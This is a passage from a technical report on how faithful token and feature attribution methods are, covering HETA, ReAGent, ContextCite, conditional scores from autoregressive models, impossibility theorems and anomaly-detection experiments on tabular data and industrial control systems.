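The frozen version had the smaller residual on all 60 questions at 50 steps and on 57 of them at 200 steps. Nguyen checked the code on a linear model, where Integrated Gradients should be exact, and it was. These results are good evidence that switching between experts causes most of the error. Pilot runs on two other mixture-of-experts models showed the same general pattern, though freezing didn't bring the residual close to zero on either.

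Freezing the router also changes what the attributions explain. In the example with the jump, freezing the function to x + 2 makes Integrated Gradients complete, but it also changes the output at the baseline from 0 to 2, so the output difference to explain no longer includes the jump.

Nguyen compared this with Steerling-8B, a masked diffusion model that reveals its tokens in an order fixed during generation. The residual fell from 26% at 128 steps to 18% at 256, and an instruction-tuned version reached 13% at 2,048. The models differ in many other ways, so this comparison is weaker evidence than the frozen router provides.

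The token ranking can still be useful when the residual is large. When Nguyen deleted OLMoE's input tokens in order of attribution, the effect was greater than with random orders for 91% of the targets. The residual was only weakly related to how well the ranking did on such tests. The residual matters more when someone reads the attributions as shares of the total, such as the 29% that went to the generated prefix.

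### Adding curvature with HETA

*Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (Pramanik, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) tries to deal with flat gradients by measuring curvature. On a day when both thermometers read 0, both gradients are zero, yet changing one reading by a standard deviation adds 2.63 nats. The *Hessian*, the table of all second derivatives, reveals this sensitivity.

HETA gives input token i the score

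Mᵢ × (0.5 × Sᵢ + 0.5 × Iᵢ)

- Mᵢ is the token's share of the information that flows to the target position through the attention layers.
- Sᵢ measures the curvature of the target's log-probability with respect to the token's embedding.
- Iᵢ is the KL divergence between the model's predictions with and without the token.

The full Hessian is too large to compute, so HETA estimates parts of it by multiplying it by random vectors. Computing Iᵢ also requires masking each token in turn. For the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, Pramanik and colleagues calculated the curvature in only the last six layers. They acknowledge that HETA is slower and needs more memory than other methods, and is less efficient on long texts.

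High curvature doesn't mean that a value is unusual. In the thermometer example, the second derivatives are the same for every record, so Sᵢ would be the same on a day when the thermometers disagree as on an ordinary day. The formula for Sᵢ also includes only each token's curvature with itself and leaves out the terms that link two tokens, although Pramanik and colleagues say that HETA captures interactions. The thermometers' disagreement arises from such a term. Since no part of the score can be negative, HETA also doesn't show whether an input raised or lowered the target's probability.

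Pramanik and colleagues report that HETA beat all nine other methods on every measure in their own tests, often by a wide margin. On GPT-J, it scored 10.3 on one measure of faithfulness, and the next best method scored 2.05.

In these figures, the GPT-J scores for five of the nine other methods match, apart from rounding, the six-model averages that Zhao and Shan (2024) reported in *ReAGent*. Four of those five rows also have a different method's name from the one in *ReAGent*. For example, the row for attention rollout, which traces attention through the layers, contains the numbers that Zhao and Shan gave for LIME.

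Another test used texts that combined an irrelevant story with a science passage containing the answer. The measure subtracts the story's share of the attribution from the science passage's share. It therefore can't exceed 1 for a method without negative scores, but the reported values for HETA are between 4.25 and 5.10. Until someone resolves these discrepancies, the results are weak evidence that HETA is more faithful than simpler methods.

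### Replacing words with ReAGent

Deleting words from a text usually makes it ungrammatical, and replacing them with random words makes it nonsense. ReAGent instead takes its replacements from RoBERTa, a language model that fills in masked words. This resembles conditional replacement, except that the conditional probabilities come from RoBERTa rather than the model being explained.

The method starts with random scores for the input tokens and repeats a short cycle:

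1. Choose 30% of the tokens at random and replace them with RoBERTa's predictions.
2. Measure how far the probability of the target token falls.
3. Raise the scores of the replaced tokens and lower the others if the probability fell, or do the reverse if it rose.

If the probability of "appeal" falls from 0.40 to 0.10, the method adds 0.62 to the score of each replaced token and subtracts 0.62 from the score of every other token, then rescales the scores to add up to one. The cycle ends when replacing the 70% of tokens with the lowest scores leaves the target among the model's top three predictions. Zhao and Shan average the scores from three such runs.

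ReAGent needs only the model's output probabilities, so it works on models with private weights. But ReAGent rescales every score to be positive, so a word that made "appeal" less likely gets a low score instead of a negative one.

With plausible replacements, a run took between 108 and 364 cycles on average, depending on the model, compared with 3,126 to 4,878 with random words. This is good evidence that plausible replacements save computation. They didn't clearly make the scores more faithful, since random words did better on one of the two measures for all six models. The comparison also doesn't separate the effect of the replacement type from the effect of the extra sampling in the random-word runs.

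Zhao and Shan tested ReAGent against seven other methods on six models with up to 6.7 billion parameters. In one task, they gave the model a text that mentions Tennessee, added an irrelevant sentence and checked which words led it to predict "Nashville". ReAGent had the best average score in 17 of 18 comparisons and the best individual score in more than half of the tests. The largest differences were on tasks where the context strongly suggested one answer.

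### Fitting a linear model with ContextCite

Removing one sentence at a time is slow for long texts. It also misses repeated information. If two sentences both mention the appeal, removing either one may change nothing. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) removes many sentences at once and uses a regression to work out how much each one mattered.

ContextCite keeps the generated response fixed and removes a random subset of the source's sentences, half of them on average. It records the probability p that the model now assigns to the original response and converts it to a *logit-scaled probability*, ln(p ÷ (1 − p)). After repeating this for a number of random subsets, it fits a linear model that predicts this value from which sentences were present, and each sentence's weight in the linear model is its attribution. The user can also compute attributions for only part of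 the response, such as "appeal", in which case the words before it stay fixed.

Converting probabilities to log-odds makes a linear model more suitable. Suppose "appeal" has probability 0.01 with neither of two relevant sentences, 0.10 with either one and 0.55 with both. Adding one sentence raises the probability by 0.09, and then adding the other raises it by 0.45, so no single weight per sentence fits. In log-odds, each sentence adds 2.40.

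The regression method is LASSO, which penalises large weights and sets many of them to zero. It works well if only a few sentences matter, and Cohen-Wang and colleagues found that this was usually true for summaries and answers to questions. In one example with 98 sentences, ContextCite needed 32 passes. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) applies the same procedure to individual tokens.

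Repeated information remains difficult for a linear model. Suppose either of two sentences is enough to give "appeal" a probability of 0.9, and removing both lowers it to 0.01. Removing one sentence at a time gives each a score of zero. A linear fit over all four combinations gives each a weight of 3.40 before LASSO's penalty, which shows that both matter. But the fitted model overestimates the probability when both are present, because it adds the second weight in full. Pramanik and colleagues also criticise ContextCite as sensitive to redundancy.

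One advantage of ContextCite is that its surrogate can be checked directly, by comparing its predictions with the language model's behaviour on new subsets of sentences. Cohen-Wang and colleagues use a version of this check to compare attribution methods on question answering and news summaries, with two small language models. They report that ContextCite effectively finds the responsible sentences. However, this measure favours ContextCite, because its regression is trained to predict the effect of random removals. Their other measure, the fall in log-probability after removing the highest-scoring sentences, is closer to what an editor would want to know.

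*AttriBoT* (2024) uses several approximations to reduce the computation needed to attribute an output by removing one sentence at a time. One approximation scores large blocks of text before the sentences within them, and another replaces the original language model with a smaller one. Smaller replacement models produced attributions that were less faithful to the original model's.

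## Whether conditional scores are faithful explanations or surrogates

AttriBoT can use a smaller model to explain a larger one. Conditional scores instead come from the same model that scored the record, but whether that makes them faithful depends on how faithfulness is defined.

### Two definitions of faithfulness

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, call an explanation faithful if it accurately represents the reasoning process behind the model's prediction. They distinguish this from plausibility, which is how convincing the explanation is to people. In their example, a judge sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation. If the explanation is convincing but misdescribes the model, the judge may rely on it, which could be the worst outcome.

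Jacovi and Goldberg warn that "inherently interpretable" is only a claim until someone tests it, and that such models should face the same tests as post-hoc methods. Conditional scores therefore can't be assumed faithful just because they are intrinsic. Every explanation simplifies the model, so it will fail on some inputs. Jacovi and Goldberg would rather measure how faithful an explanation is for particular models and inputs than label it faithful or unfaithful.

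A "reasoning process" is hard to test directly. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen and colleagues (2026) replace it with two conditions about interventions, which are deliberate changes to the input or to the model's internal values:

- **Agreement:** the attribution predicts how much each intervention will change the output, to within a chosen tolerance.
- **Validity:** the model's training prepared it for the changed input.

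Suppose an attribution score of 1.2 nats means that the word "judges" raises the log-probability of "appeal" by that amount. Agreement requires that hiding "judges" lowers the log-probability by about 1.2 nats. Validity requires that the model was trained on inputs with hidden words, because otherwise the drop might only be an effect of the unfamiliar input. Under this definition, an explanation is faithful with respect to a stated set of interventions, so the same scores can be faithful for one set but not another.

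### The argument for conditional scores

The case for conditional scores as explanations has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The record's surprisal is the sum of the conditional scores.
2. The model computes every one of these scores to produce the surprisal.
3. Each score belongs to one feature.
4. Therefore, each score is that feature's contribution to the surprisal.

The chain rule guarantees that the scores add up to the total, and an autoregressive model has to compute every term. The claim that each score belongs to one feature is weaker. The score sᵢ measures the improbability of xᵢ, but it depends on all of x₁, …, xᵢ. In a record with 30 columns, the last score depends on all 30 values, and the first value can affect all 30 scores.

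Suppose the merchant in the invented card payment was really a travel agency, which has probability 0.02, and the model then gives the amount a surprisal of 2.50 nats. For simplicity, assume the scores for the country and time stay the same.

| Feature | Score at a petrol station | Score at a travel agency | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merchant | 2.30 | 3.91 | +1.61 |
| Country | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0 |
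| Time | 1.61 | 1.61 | 0 |
| Amount | 7.60 | 2.50 | −5.10 |
| Whole payment | 11.56 | 8.07 | −3.49 |

Correcting the merchant makes the payment much more probable, even though the merchant's own score goes up. Anyone who took the 2.30 nats to be the merchant's whole contribution would have expected the payment's score to fall by at most that much.

In general, if someone replaces feature i, then

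change in surprisal = change in sᵢ + changes in sᵢ₊₁, …, sₙ

Reading each score as its feature's contribution leaves out the feature's effect on later scores. The last feature is the only exception, because no later score depends on it.

According to Jacovi and Goldberg, all heatmaps of this kind rely on the assumption that different parts of the input contribute independently. Conditional scores satisfy this assumption only if the features are independent under the model.

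### A narrower claim that holds

A defender of conditional scores can retreat to a narrower claim: the scores correctly state where in the sequence the record lost its probability.

This claim can also be tested by an intervention, which is to cut features off the end of the record. The payment's surprisal is 3.96 nats without the amount and 2.35 nats without the amount and the time. Each cut lowers the surprisal by exactly the score of the feature it removes, so agreement holds with a tolerance of zero. Validity also holds, because the model learned to predict each feature from the ones before it and so trained on every shortened record.

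The score always matches the effect of cutting the record short, because the two are the same number. But an analyst can't learn from it what would happen if only the merchant were missing.

Removing one feature while keeping all the others lowers the surprisal by −ln p(xᵢ | all other features). Scores computed this way count the mismatch between July and snow twice. Each of the two kinds of score is faithful to a different intervention.

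### The same function with a different mechanism

Three yes/no columns need only seven conditional probabilities: one for the first column, two for the second and four for the third. Someone could store these in a lookup table, or train a transformer that computes the same seven numbers. The two systems would give every record identical conditional scores.

This is a strength by one common standard. Jacovi and Goldberg find that many tests of faithfulness assume that two models make the same predictions if and only if they use the same reasoning. Under that assumption, an explanation method fails if it gives different explanations for two models that make the same predictions. Sarpong and Commey list a similar property, *implementation invariance*, among the axioms for attribution methods.

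But the lookup table retrieves a stored number, while the transformer combines its inputs through many layers. Conditional scores describe the function the model computes but not how the model computes it, so they aren't faithful explanations if a faithful explanation has to describe the computation.

Even as descriptions of a function, conditional scores pass the test only if the output is the full list of conditional probabilities. A model that reads the month first and one that reads the weather first can give every record the same total but swap the scores of July and snow. If the output is only the total, the two models compute the same function but have opposite explanations, so the method fails the test. This matters to an analyst who uses only the totals, because one detector could replace the other without changing any alarms.

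Madsen and colleagues (2026) raise a related objection to post-hoc methods. Training runs that reach the same accuracy can produce models with contradictory attributions, so even a faithful explanation describes only the model from one run. They propose fixing the terms of the explanation before training. Fixing the column order does something similar for conditional scores, although it doesn't make the chosen order right.

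### Decisions made after the model

A detector usually acts on the surprisal. If the bank flags every payment above 9 nats, the petrol station payment, at 11.56 nats, triggers an alarm. Raising the threshold to 12 removes the alarm but leaves every conditional score unchanged. The scores explain the surprisal, but the alarm also depends on the threshold.

The difference grows if the bank adds other rules. Suppose it flags only payments above €500. The amount is then necessary for every alarm, even when the amount was ordinary and scored close to zero.

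CausalTAD multiplies each column's score by the number of factors the column belongs to, so the detector's output is the sum of the weighted scores, not the raw ones. The weighted scores are therefore the faithful account of that output, even if the weights are hard to justify. If a second network combines the scores in a more complicated way, its output no longer divides into one score per column, and explaining it requires a post-hoc method.

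### When conditional scores become a surrogate

A company might already have a detector that gives no explanations, and train an autoregressive model to explain the detector's alarms. The model's conditional scores are then a surrogate explanation. The same scores would be an intrinsic explanation if the model's own surprisal had triggered the alarm, so the label depends on what the scores are supposed to explain.

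LIME, ContextCite and the method of Alvarez-Melis and colleagues for ordinary classifiers all build a surrogate by fitting a model to the original model's outputs. The company's surrogate, an autoregressive model, would instead learn only from the records, so nothing in its training would connect it to the detector it is supposed to explain.

The usual check on a surrogate is its *fidelity*, which Jacovi and Goldberg define as how accurately it mimics the original model's decisions. Low fidelity is a good reason to reject a surrogate, but passing this check isn't enough to make its attributions trustworthy.

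For example, suppose a detector takes only the currency as input and flags rare ones, and every country in the data has its own currency. An autoregressive model that takes the country first could flag exactly the same payments, so its fidelity would be perfect. But for a payment from a country with probability 0.01, the model would attribute 4.61 nats to the country and zero to the currency, although the detector never received the country.

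People also use "surrogate" more loosely, for a model that stands in for the real process behind the data. Conditional scores always depend on such a model, so a score can be faithful to the model but wrong about the real process. For example, if the bank's training records included hardly any Sundays, the model might give Sunday a probability of 0.001 and a score of 6.91 nats. If customers actually make one payment in seven on a Sunday, the score should be 1.95 nats.

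Jacovi and Goldberg argue that an explanation must account for a model's mistakes as well as its correct predictions, so people's views on which features should matter can't be used to test its faithfulness. If an explanation highlights that a payment was made on a Sunday and an investigator sees nothing odd about that, the fault may be in the model rather than the explanation.

### Gradients and perturbations under the same test

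Madsen and colleagues (2026) argue that gradients tend to fail on agreement, because people usually want to know the effect of removing a feature or changing it substantially. In the example of the two disagreeing thermometers, the gradient predicts a fall of 1.05 nats when the first reading is corrected by 0.1, close to the actual fall of 1.03. But when the reading is corrected from 2 to 0, the gradient predicts twice the actual fall.

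Perturbation methods are more likely to lack validity. *Robust Infidelity* (2023) measured how repeated masking changed the internal representations of text classifiers and found that the masked texts were unlike the inputs the models normally handle. The effects of masking also differed between models, so it is a poor way to compare their interpretability.

These risks don't make every post-hoc attribution wrong. A gradient can be accurate if the model is close to linear over the change in question, and masking can be valid if training included masked inputs.

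### Impossibility theorems

In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove a stronger negative result about methods that are both linear and complete relative to a baseline. A method is linear if, when the model is a sum of separate functions of single features, each feature gets the attribution it would get from its own function alone. Integrated Gradients and SHAP satisfy both conditions.

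Suppose two models of a single feature both output 0 at the baseline, x = 0, and 1 at the input, x = 2. The first model's output rises steadily, while the second's rises to 2 at x = 1 and then falls. Completeness requires an attribution of 1 for both, so the attribution can't distinguish the models, even though increasing x slightly from 2 raises the first model's output and lowers the second's.

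The theorem extends this to any number of features. It makes two assumptions:

- The feature can vary continuously around its current value, and some of the baseline lies outside the range of changes in question.
- The class of possible models is rich enough to combine any behaviour near the input with a simple piecewise-linear shape elsewhere. Neural networks of moderate size usually meet this condition.

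For any attribution and any behaviour near the input, there is then a model that has both. A user deciding between two behaviours, such as rising and falling, can't be sure of doing better than random guessing from the attribution alone.

This guarantee covers the worst case and might not describe trained networks, so Bilodeau and colleagues also tested networks trained on real tables and images. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing at predicting whether increasing a feature would raise the output and whether the output was sensitive to the feature. Plain gradients could do better on simple tables, but no method clearly beat guessing on images.

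Sarpong and Commey overstate the theorem when they describe it as showing that no attribution method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the gradient, which is not complete, always detects sensitivity to sufficiently small changes.

The theorem doesn't directly cover conditional scores either. Raw scores have no baseline, so they are not complete in this sense. Subtracting each column's average surprisal over normal records makes them complete, and they are also linear, because with independent features each score depends only on its own column. But the proof also relies on models whose output can take almost any shape away from the input. A surprisal can't, because the probabilities must sum to one.

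A conditional score still does not show whether a value is above or below the model's prediction. Suppose two models describe a temperature with a bell curve whose standard deviation is 1 degree, one centred on 18 degrees and the other on 22. A reading of 20 scores 2.92 nats under both, although a slightly higher reading would be less probable under the first model and more probable under the second.

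Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know and then querying the model many times. With an autoregressive model, this takes little computation for the last feature, because the output already includes the probability of every alternative value. For an earlier feature, the analyst has to change the value and score the rest of the record again.

Other theorems deal with correlated features, where conditional scores are most sensitive to order. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that if features are collinear, meaning they largely duplicate each other, no ranking of them can be faithful, stable and complete at once. It includes versions for boosted trees, lasso regression and neural networks. The proofs are written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step, but they start from 14 axioms, which the computer does not check.

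*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) reaches a negative result for very simple functions with only one group of correlated features. It proposes attributing the output to groups of features instead. Conditional scores allow this when the group's members are adjacent in the ordering, but a joint score for July and snow doesn't show which of the two entries to check.

### Training a language model for attribution

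Madsen and colleagues (2026) conclude that models should be trained to handle the interventions their explanations rely on. They all belong to the Guide Labs team that built Steerling-8B, so the evidence for the approach comes from its developers. Andreas Madsen also co-wrote the 2021 and 2024 interpretability papers discussed earlier, so those papers are not independent support.

An ordinary autoregressive language model has no input that means "no information here", because it was never trained to treat an all-zero embedding or a padding token that way. Steerling-8B is a masked diffusion model, so it is trained to treat its mask token as missing information. During instruction tuning, the model only had to learn to produce the answers, but Guide Labs kept masking words in the prompts so that prompts with hidden words would still resemble its training data.

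*Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (2023) had already used masking during fine-tuning, on models that fill in missing words. After this fine-tuning, occlusion was consistently more faithful than gradient methods. The paper doesn't compare the results with ordinary fine-tuning, because the faithfulness measure would be invalid without masking in training. It suggests that autoregressive models could learn from randomly masked inputs while still predicting the next token, but leaves this to future work.

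Steerling-8B's own input attributions don't take full advantage of this training. They use Integrated Gradients, with the mask token's embedding as the baseline. In training, each position held either a mask or a real token, never a blend of the two, so training prepared the model for the ends of the path from mask to token but not obviously for the points between them. Guide Labs nonetheless describes this path as one the model trained on. None of the paper's four interpretability metrics measures whether the input attributions predict the effect of masking a token.

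The model's *concept attributions* have a firmer basis. The final layers split each token's logit into three parts:

logit = known concepts + unknown concepts + residual

The known concepts come from a library of more than 33,000 topics and styles with human-readable labels. The model finds the unknown concepts itself, and the residual is what remains. The parts add up exactly, and changing a concept's value at this stage changes the logit by exactly the predicted amount.

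As with the chain rule, the sum is transparent, but an opaque network computes its terms. A concept labelled "sports" might also carry information about gender, just as the score for the amount carries information about the merchant. Guide Labs calls this concept leakage and trains the model to reduce it.

After instruction tuning, known and unknown concepts together accounted for 89% of the contributions to the logits, measured by absolute value. The share that people can interpret is smaller because the unknown concepts have no labels.

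To measure how much the concept layers reduce performance, Guide Labs trained autoregressive and diffusion models with and without them, over a thousandfold range of computation. It reports that the reduction did not grow with scale and that all four interpretability metrics improved. The concept layers make up about 89% of the parameters in a 10-million-parameter model but only 4% at 8 billion. These runs are the best evidence that autoregressive models can also support concept attribution. They don't show the same for input attribution, because the autoregressive versions were not trained with masks.

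Comparisons with other models are less encouraging after instruction tuning. The table gives average scores on seven benchmarks for the base models and on a different set of six for the instruction-tuned ones.

| Model | Base | Instruction-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 51.6 | 33.6 |
| Llama 2 7B | 48.2 | 27.9 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 49.3 | 37.4 |
| Llama 3 8B | 60.0 | 55.4 |
| LLaDA 8B | 61.8 | 54.7 |
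| OLMo 2 7B | 67.3 | 51.7 |

The gap of about 10% that Guide Labs reports applies to the base models. The instruction-tuned version is about 26% below the average of the other five. The other models had more training computation, so the gaps don't measure only the performance lost to interpretability.

The masking that makes the explanations valid can also lower the model's benchmark scores. During pretraining, Guide Labs gradually raised the typical share of hidden tokens from 20% to 80%. Scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, began to fall at about the midpoint and eventually dropped about a quarter from their peak. Guide Labs then continued training from the final checkpoint in two ways, each for 10 billion tokens. The MMLU score rose from 29.8% to 41.6% when the share of hidden tokens was drawn evenly from the whole range, but fell to 28.0% with heavy masking.

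## Experiments that compare the methods

Faithfulness is hard to test directly, but anomaly detection allows a simpler test. A researcher changes one value in an ordinary record and checks whether the attribution ranks that column first.

This measures whether an attribution finds the cause of an anomaly. An attribution can be faithful to the detector and still miss the cause if the detector is wrong. Comparing several methods on the same detector reduces this problem, since they all explain the same mistakes.

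The following studies offer some indirect evidence about conditional scores, because several of the attribution methods are closely related to those scores. None of the detectors is autoregressive across the features of a record, although one study uses networks that are autoregressive in time.

### Altering one column at random

Takeishi and Kawahara (2020), in *On Anomaly Interpretation via Shapley Values*, ran this kind of test on six public datasets with between 6 and 274 columns. They took a normal row, chose a column at random and moved its value up or down by one to two standard deviations. In the one dataset with yes/no columns, they flipped the value instead. They repeated this 100 times for each dataset and method.

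Their measure is the mean reciprocal rank. The altered column scores 1 if the method ranks it first, 1/2 if second, 1/3 if third and so on, and the measure is the average of these scores.

Two of their detectors give a simple score for each column. One is a mixture of bell curves, and its simple score is the column's surprisal, ignoring the other columns. The other is a variational autoencoder, which compresses a row and rebuilds it, and its simple score is the error in the column's rebuilt value.

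Takeishi and Kawahara's own method computes Shapley values, but with a new rule for features that are absent. Instead of replacing them with typical values, it looks for the values that make the record least anomalous:

v(S) = the lowest anomaly score of any nearby record with the same values in S

In the two-thermometer example, with readings of 2 and 0, fixing only the first reading lets the second move to 1.8, which lowers the surprisal to 2.00 nats. Fixing only the second lets the first move to 0, which lowers the surprisal to zero. The Shapley values are therefore 6.26 and 4.26, equal to the conditional scores averaged over both orders. The two methods agree whenever the data follow a single multivariate normal distribution, because the lowest surprisal possible with some features fixed then equals the surprisal of those features alone, apart from a constant.

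The match is less close in practice because Takeishi and Kawahara average the results of a few searches to avoid running a separate one for every group of features. This would change the thermometers' values to about 7.33 and 3.20. The method still resembles averaged conditional scores more than the others in their study do.

The table averages their results over the six datasets.

| Method | Mixture of bell curves | Autoencoder |
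|---|---|---|
| Simple score for each column | 0.51 | 0.72 |
| Linear surrogate | 0.55 | 0.56 |
| Integrated Gradients from the mean | 0.62 | 0.68 |
| SHAP, eight typical records as replacements | 0.48 | 0.43 |
| SHAP, eight most similar records as replacements | 0.64 | 0.66 |
| Takeishi and Kawahara's Shapley values | 0.78 | 0.72 |

For the mixture, the new method did clearly better than scoring each column on its own. The largest gap was on a dataset with 166 columns, where the new method scored 0.95 and the simple method only 0.06. A value that moves by one or two standard deviations is often still ordinary for its column, so a method has to use the other columns to detect the change.

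The autoencoder's reconstruction errors already take the other columns into account, and on average they did as well as the Shapley values. This is the most encouraging result here for scores that come directly from a detector.

Individual results varied a lot around the averages. On a set of network attacks, the mixture's simple scores reached 0.87, while the new method reached only 0.56. Takeishi and Kawahara note that their alterations were independent of the rest of the row, which probably helped the simple scores. When they altered three columns at once, the differences between methods were generally smaller.

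They also tested real anomalies. Nobody knew which columns had caused these, so they used the column that differed most between the normal and anomalous rows of each dataset as a substitute. The results were less consistent. With the mixture, the new method did much better than the simple scores on thyroid data (0.97 versus 0.75) but worse on breast cancer data (0.28 versus 0.36). This is weaker evidence than the altered rows, because a column that separates the two groups overall may not be why a particular row is anomalous.

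### How many features an analyst needs to see

An analyst might need only a sensible order for looking at the features, not a number for each one. *Sequential Feature Explanations for Anomaly Detection* (Siddiqui, Fern and colleagues, 2015) proposed showing the analyst one feature at a time until they recognise the anomaly. An explanation is better if the analyst needs to see fewer features.

A later version of the paper, also by Siddiqui, Fern and colleagues, compares two families of methods. *Marginal* methods start with the feature that looks most abnormal on its own. At each later step, the sequential version adds the feature that makes the revealed combination least probable. Since p(revealed features, xⱼ) = p(revealed features) × p(xⱼ | revealed features), this is the feature with the highest conditional score given the ones already revealed. The sequential version therefore uses the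 conditional scores to order the features in each record.

*Dropout* methods start from the complete record and measure how much its density rises when one feature is removed. This ranks the features by each feature's surprisal given all the others, so the study effectively compares two kinds of score from earlier sections.

The detector was an ensemble of Gaussian mixture models, which can compute the density of any group of features. Siddiqui and colleagues tested it on more than 10,000 small benchmarks, which they built from ordinary labelled datasets by treating some classes as anomalies. They explained the true anomalies that the detector ranked in the top 10%.

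Siddiqui and colleagues simulated an analyst because human analysts could not have judged so many cases. For each group of features, they trained a separate random forest on the labels. The simulated analyst recognises an anomaly once the forest for the revealed features puts the anomaly's probability of being normal below a threshold. They averaged the results over thresholds of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3.

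All the methods beat a random order. The marginal methods were significantly better than dropout on four of the seven main datasets and never significantly worse. On a dataset of space shuttle readings, dropout was close to random. On a large network intrusion dataset with 45 features, the marginal methods needed only about one feature on average.

Siddiqui and colleagues suggest that dropout gives a weak signal early on because removing a single feature often changes little. Duplicate features, such as country and currency, would cause this problem.

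Taking the revealed features into account made little difference on the seven main datasets, perhaps because a single feature was usually enough to recognise an anomaly. The sequential method did better on two datasets with more features. It also often did better when Siddiqui and colleagues replaced the detector's densities with the simulated analyst's own probabilities. So conditional scores may help more when the detector is good and the anomalies involve several features.

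On two datasets, a more thorough search for the best order found orders that suited the detector better, but the simulated analyst then needed more features than with the simple marginal method. This was probably because the detector and the analyst differed on what counted as abnormal. An explanation that fits the detector more closely can therefore be less useful to the person reading it.

### Attacks on industrial control systems

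Water treatment plants and factories use sensors to measure things like tank levels and actuators to control things like valves. An attacker can cause damage by falsifying either. *Attributions for ML-based ICS Anomaly Detection* (Fung, Zeng and Bauer, 2024) compared attribution methods on 156 such manipulations, each with a known target. Of these, 67 came from attacks that operators carried out on real water systems in Singapore, and 89 came from a simulated chemical plant.

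Their main detectors are three kinds of neural network that predict the next reading of every sensor and actuator from the previous 50 time steps. Like the insider threat detector of Tuor and colleagues, they are autoregressive in time but not across the features within a time step. The simplest attribution ranks the features by squared prediction error. This ranking matches that of the conditional scores given the past if each prediction is a bell curve with the same fixed width.

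Fung and colleagues compared these raw errors with three post-hoc methods. The gradient method differentiates the average error with respect to the inputs. SHAP and LEMNA (which fits a more flexible surrogate than LIME does) can explain only one output at a time, so Fung and colleagues applied them to the feature with the largest error. The comparison therefore mixes the two questions from the start of the report. The raw errors show which current values were improbable, while SHAP and LEMNA show which earlier inputs led to one of the predictions.

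The table gives the average position of the manipulated feature in each ranking, as a fraction of all features. Lower is better. A value of 0.187 means that the feature was, on average, 18.7% of the way down the ranking.

| Network | Time of attribution | Raw error | Gradient | SHAP | LEMNA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional | At the alarm | 0.187 | 0.257 | 0.224 | 0.246 |
| Convolutional | 50 steps after the attack began | 0.164 | 0.164 | 0.167 | 0.112 |
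| GRU | At the alarm | 0.141 | 0.221 | 0.193 | 0.242 |
| GRU | 50 steps after the attack began | 0.146 | 0.150 | 0.139 | 0.083 |
| LSTM | At the alarm | 0.171 | 0.248 | 0.214 | 0.236 |
| LSTM | 50 steps after the attack began | 0.177 | 0.192 | 0.171 | 0.107 |

At the moment of the alarm, the raw errors did best with all three networks, but they ranked the manipulated feature first in only 24% to 39% of the detected attacks.

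The post-hoc methods improved when their 50 steps of input started at the same time as the attack. Fung and colleagues conclude that these methods then outperform raw errors, but their figures show a clear advantage only for LEMNA. SHAP and the gradient method were roughly level with the raw errors. Operators also couldn't choose this timing in practice, because they don't know when an attack began.

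Timing matters because an attack may be detected only after its effects have spread. In one case, an attacker raised a chemical sensor's reading, but the sensor's prediction error was too small to trigger an alarm. The alarm came more than 100 seconds later, after the rest of the plant had reacted and many other readings had moved away from their predicted values. Scores based only on the past then point to the consequences of the attack, as with the hospital patient whose treatments looked stranger than the wrong diagnosis.

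Each method also did worse on some kinds of feature. With the convolutional network, the average position from raw errors was 0.162 for sensors but more than 0.30 for actuators. LEMNA did very well on actuators with continuous settings (0.034) but poorly on those with categories such as on and off (0.291). Fung and colleagues suggest this is because the methods treat categories as continuous numbers. An autoregressive model that gives each category a probability would avoid that, but they didn't test one.

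The raw errors are also not corrected for sensors that are always hard to predict, so a properly scaled conditional score may perform better than these results suggest.

Fung and colleagues averaged the scores from raw errors, gradients and LEMNA, giving gradients and LEMNA extra weight for actuators. The average gave a better ranking than any single method at most time steps, both at the alarm and from the start of the attack. They compared different weights on the same datasets, so the advantage might be smaller at a new plant.

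They also asked seven people who work with industrial control systems to rate the usefulness of such rankings from 1 to 5. A list of ten features that missed the manipulated one 5% of the time averaged 4.29. With a 40% miss rate, the average fell to 1.57, while a ranked list of all 34 features averaged 2.43. The sample is very small, but the answers suggest that a short list that often misses the manipulated feature can be less useful than a full ranking.

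### Explaining a deviation from a prediction

Idé and Abe (2023) argue in *Black-Box Anomaly Attribution* that Shapley values, Integrated Gradients and LIME are the wrong tools for explaining anomalies. They study models that predict a number y from inputs x, and ask which inputs are responsible when the observed y is far from the prediction f(x).

Suppose a model predicts that a building uses 100 kW of electricity plus 5 kW for each degree of outside temperature. At 30 degrees, it predicts 250 kW. With a baseline of 20 degrees, Integrated Gradients attributes 50 kW to the temperature. This attribution is the same whether the meter reads 250 kW, as predicted, or 300 kW.

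Explaining the deviation f(x) − y doesn't help, because the meter reading y stays fixed while the temperature changes, so subtracting it leaves the gradient unchanged. Idé and Abe prove that this constant also cancels in Shapley values, and that LIME absorbs it into the intercept of its linear model. They call all three methods "deviation-agnostic".

This proof does not apply if the target score is the surprisal. Suppose the meter readings follow a bell curve around the prediction with a standard deviation of 25 kW. The surprisal of a 300 kW reading is 2.00 nats above the minimum at 30 degrees and would be 8.00 nats above it at 20 degrees, so Integrated Gradients attributes −6.00 nats to the temperature. For a 250 kW reading, it attributes −2.00 nats. The attribution depends on the reading because the surprisal contains the square of the deviation. Idé and Abe's criticism is therefore a good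 reason to choose the target score carefully, but not to reject these methods for every anomaly score.

Their alternative, *likelihood compensation*, looks for the smallest change to the inputs that would make the observed value probable. It chooses the changes δ that minimise

[y − f(x + δ)]² ÷ 2σ² + (λ/2) Σ δᵢ² + ν Σ |δᵢ|

where σ is the standard deviation of y around the prediction. The last two terms penalise large changes and set many of them to zero, and each δᵢ is the attribution for one input. Ignoring the penalties, a reading of 300 kW gives the temperature a score of +10 degrees, since the model would have expected that reading on a 40-degree day. A reading of 200 kW gives −10.

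Likelihood compensation answers the bank investigator's question about which earlier values made the amount improbable, and the sign shows whether each would have to rise or fall. However, it corrects only the inputs. If the meter is broken, the correction is still a hotter day. The conditional score of the meter reading assigns the same 2.00 nats to the meter, and the record alone doesn't show which attribution is right.

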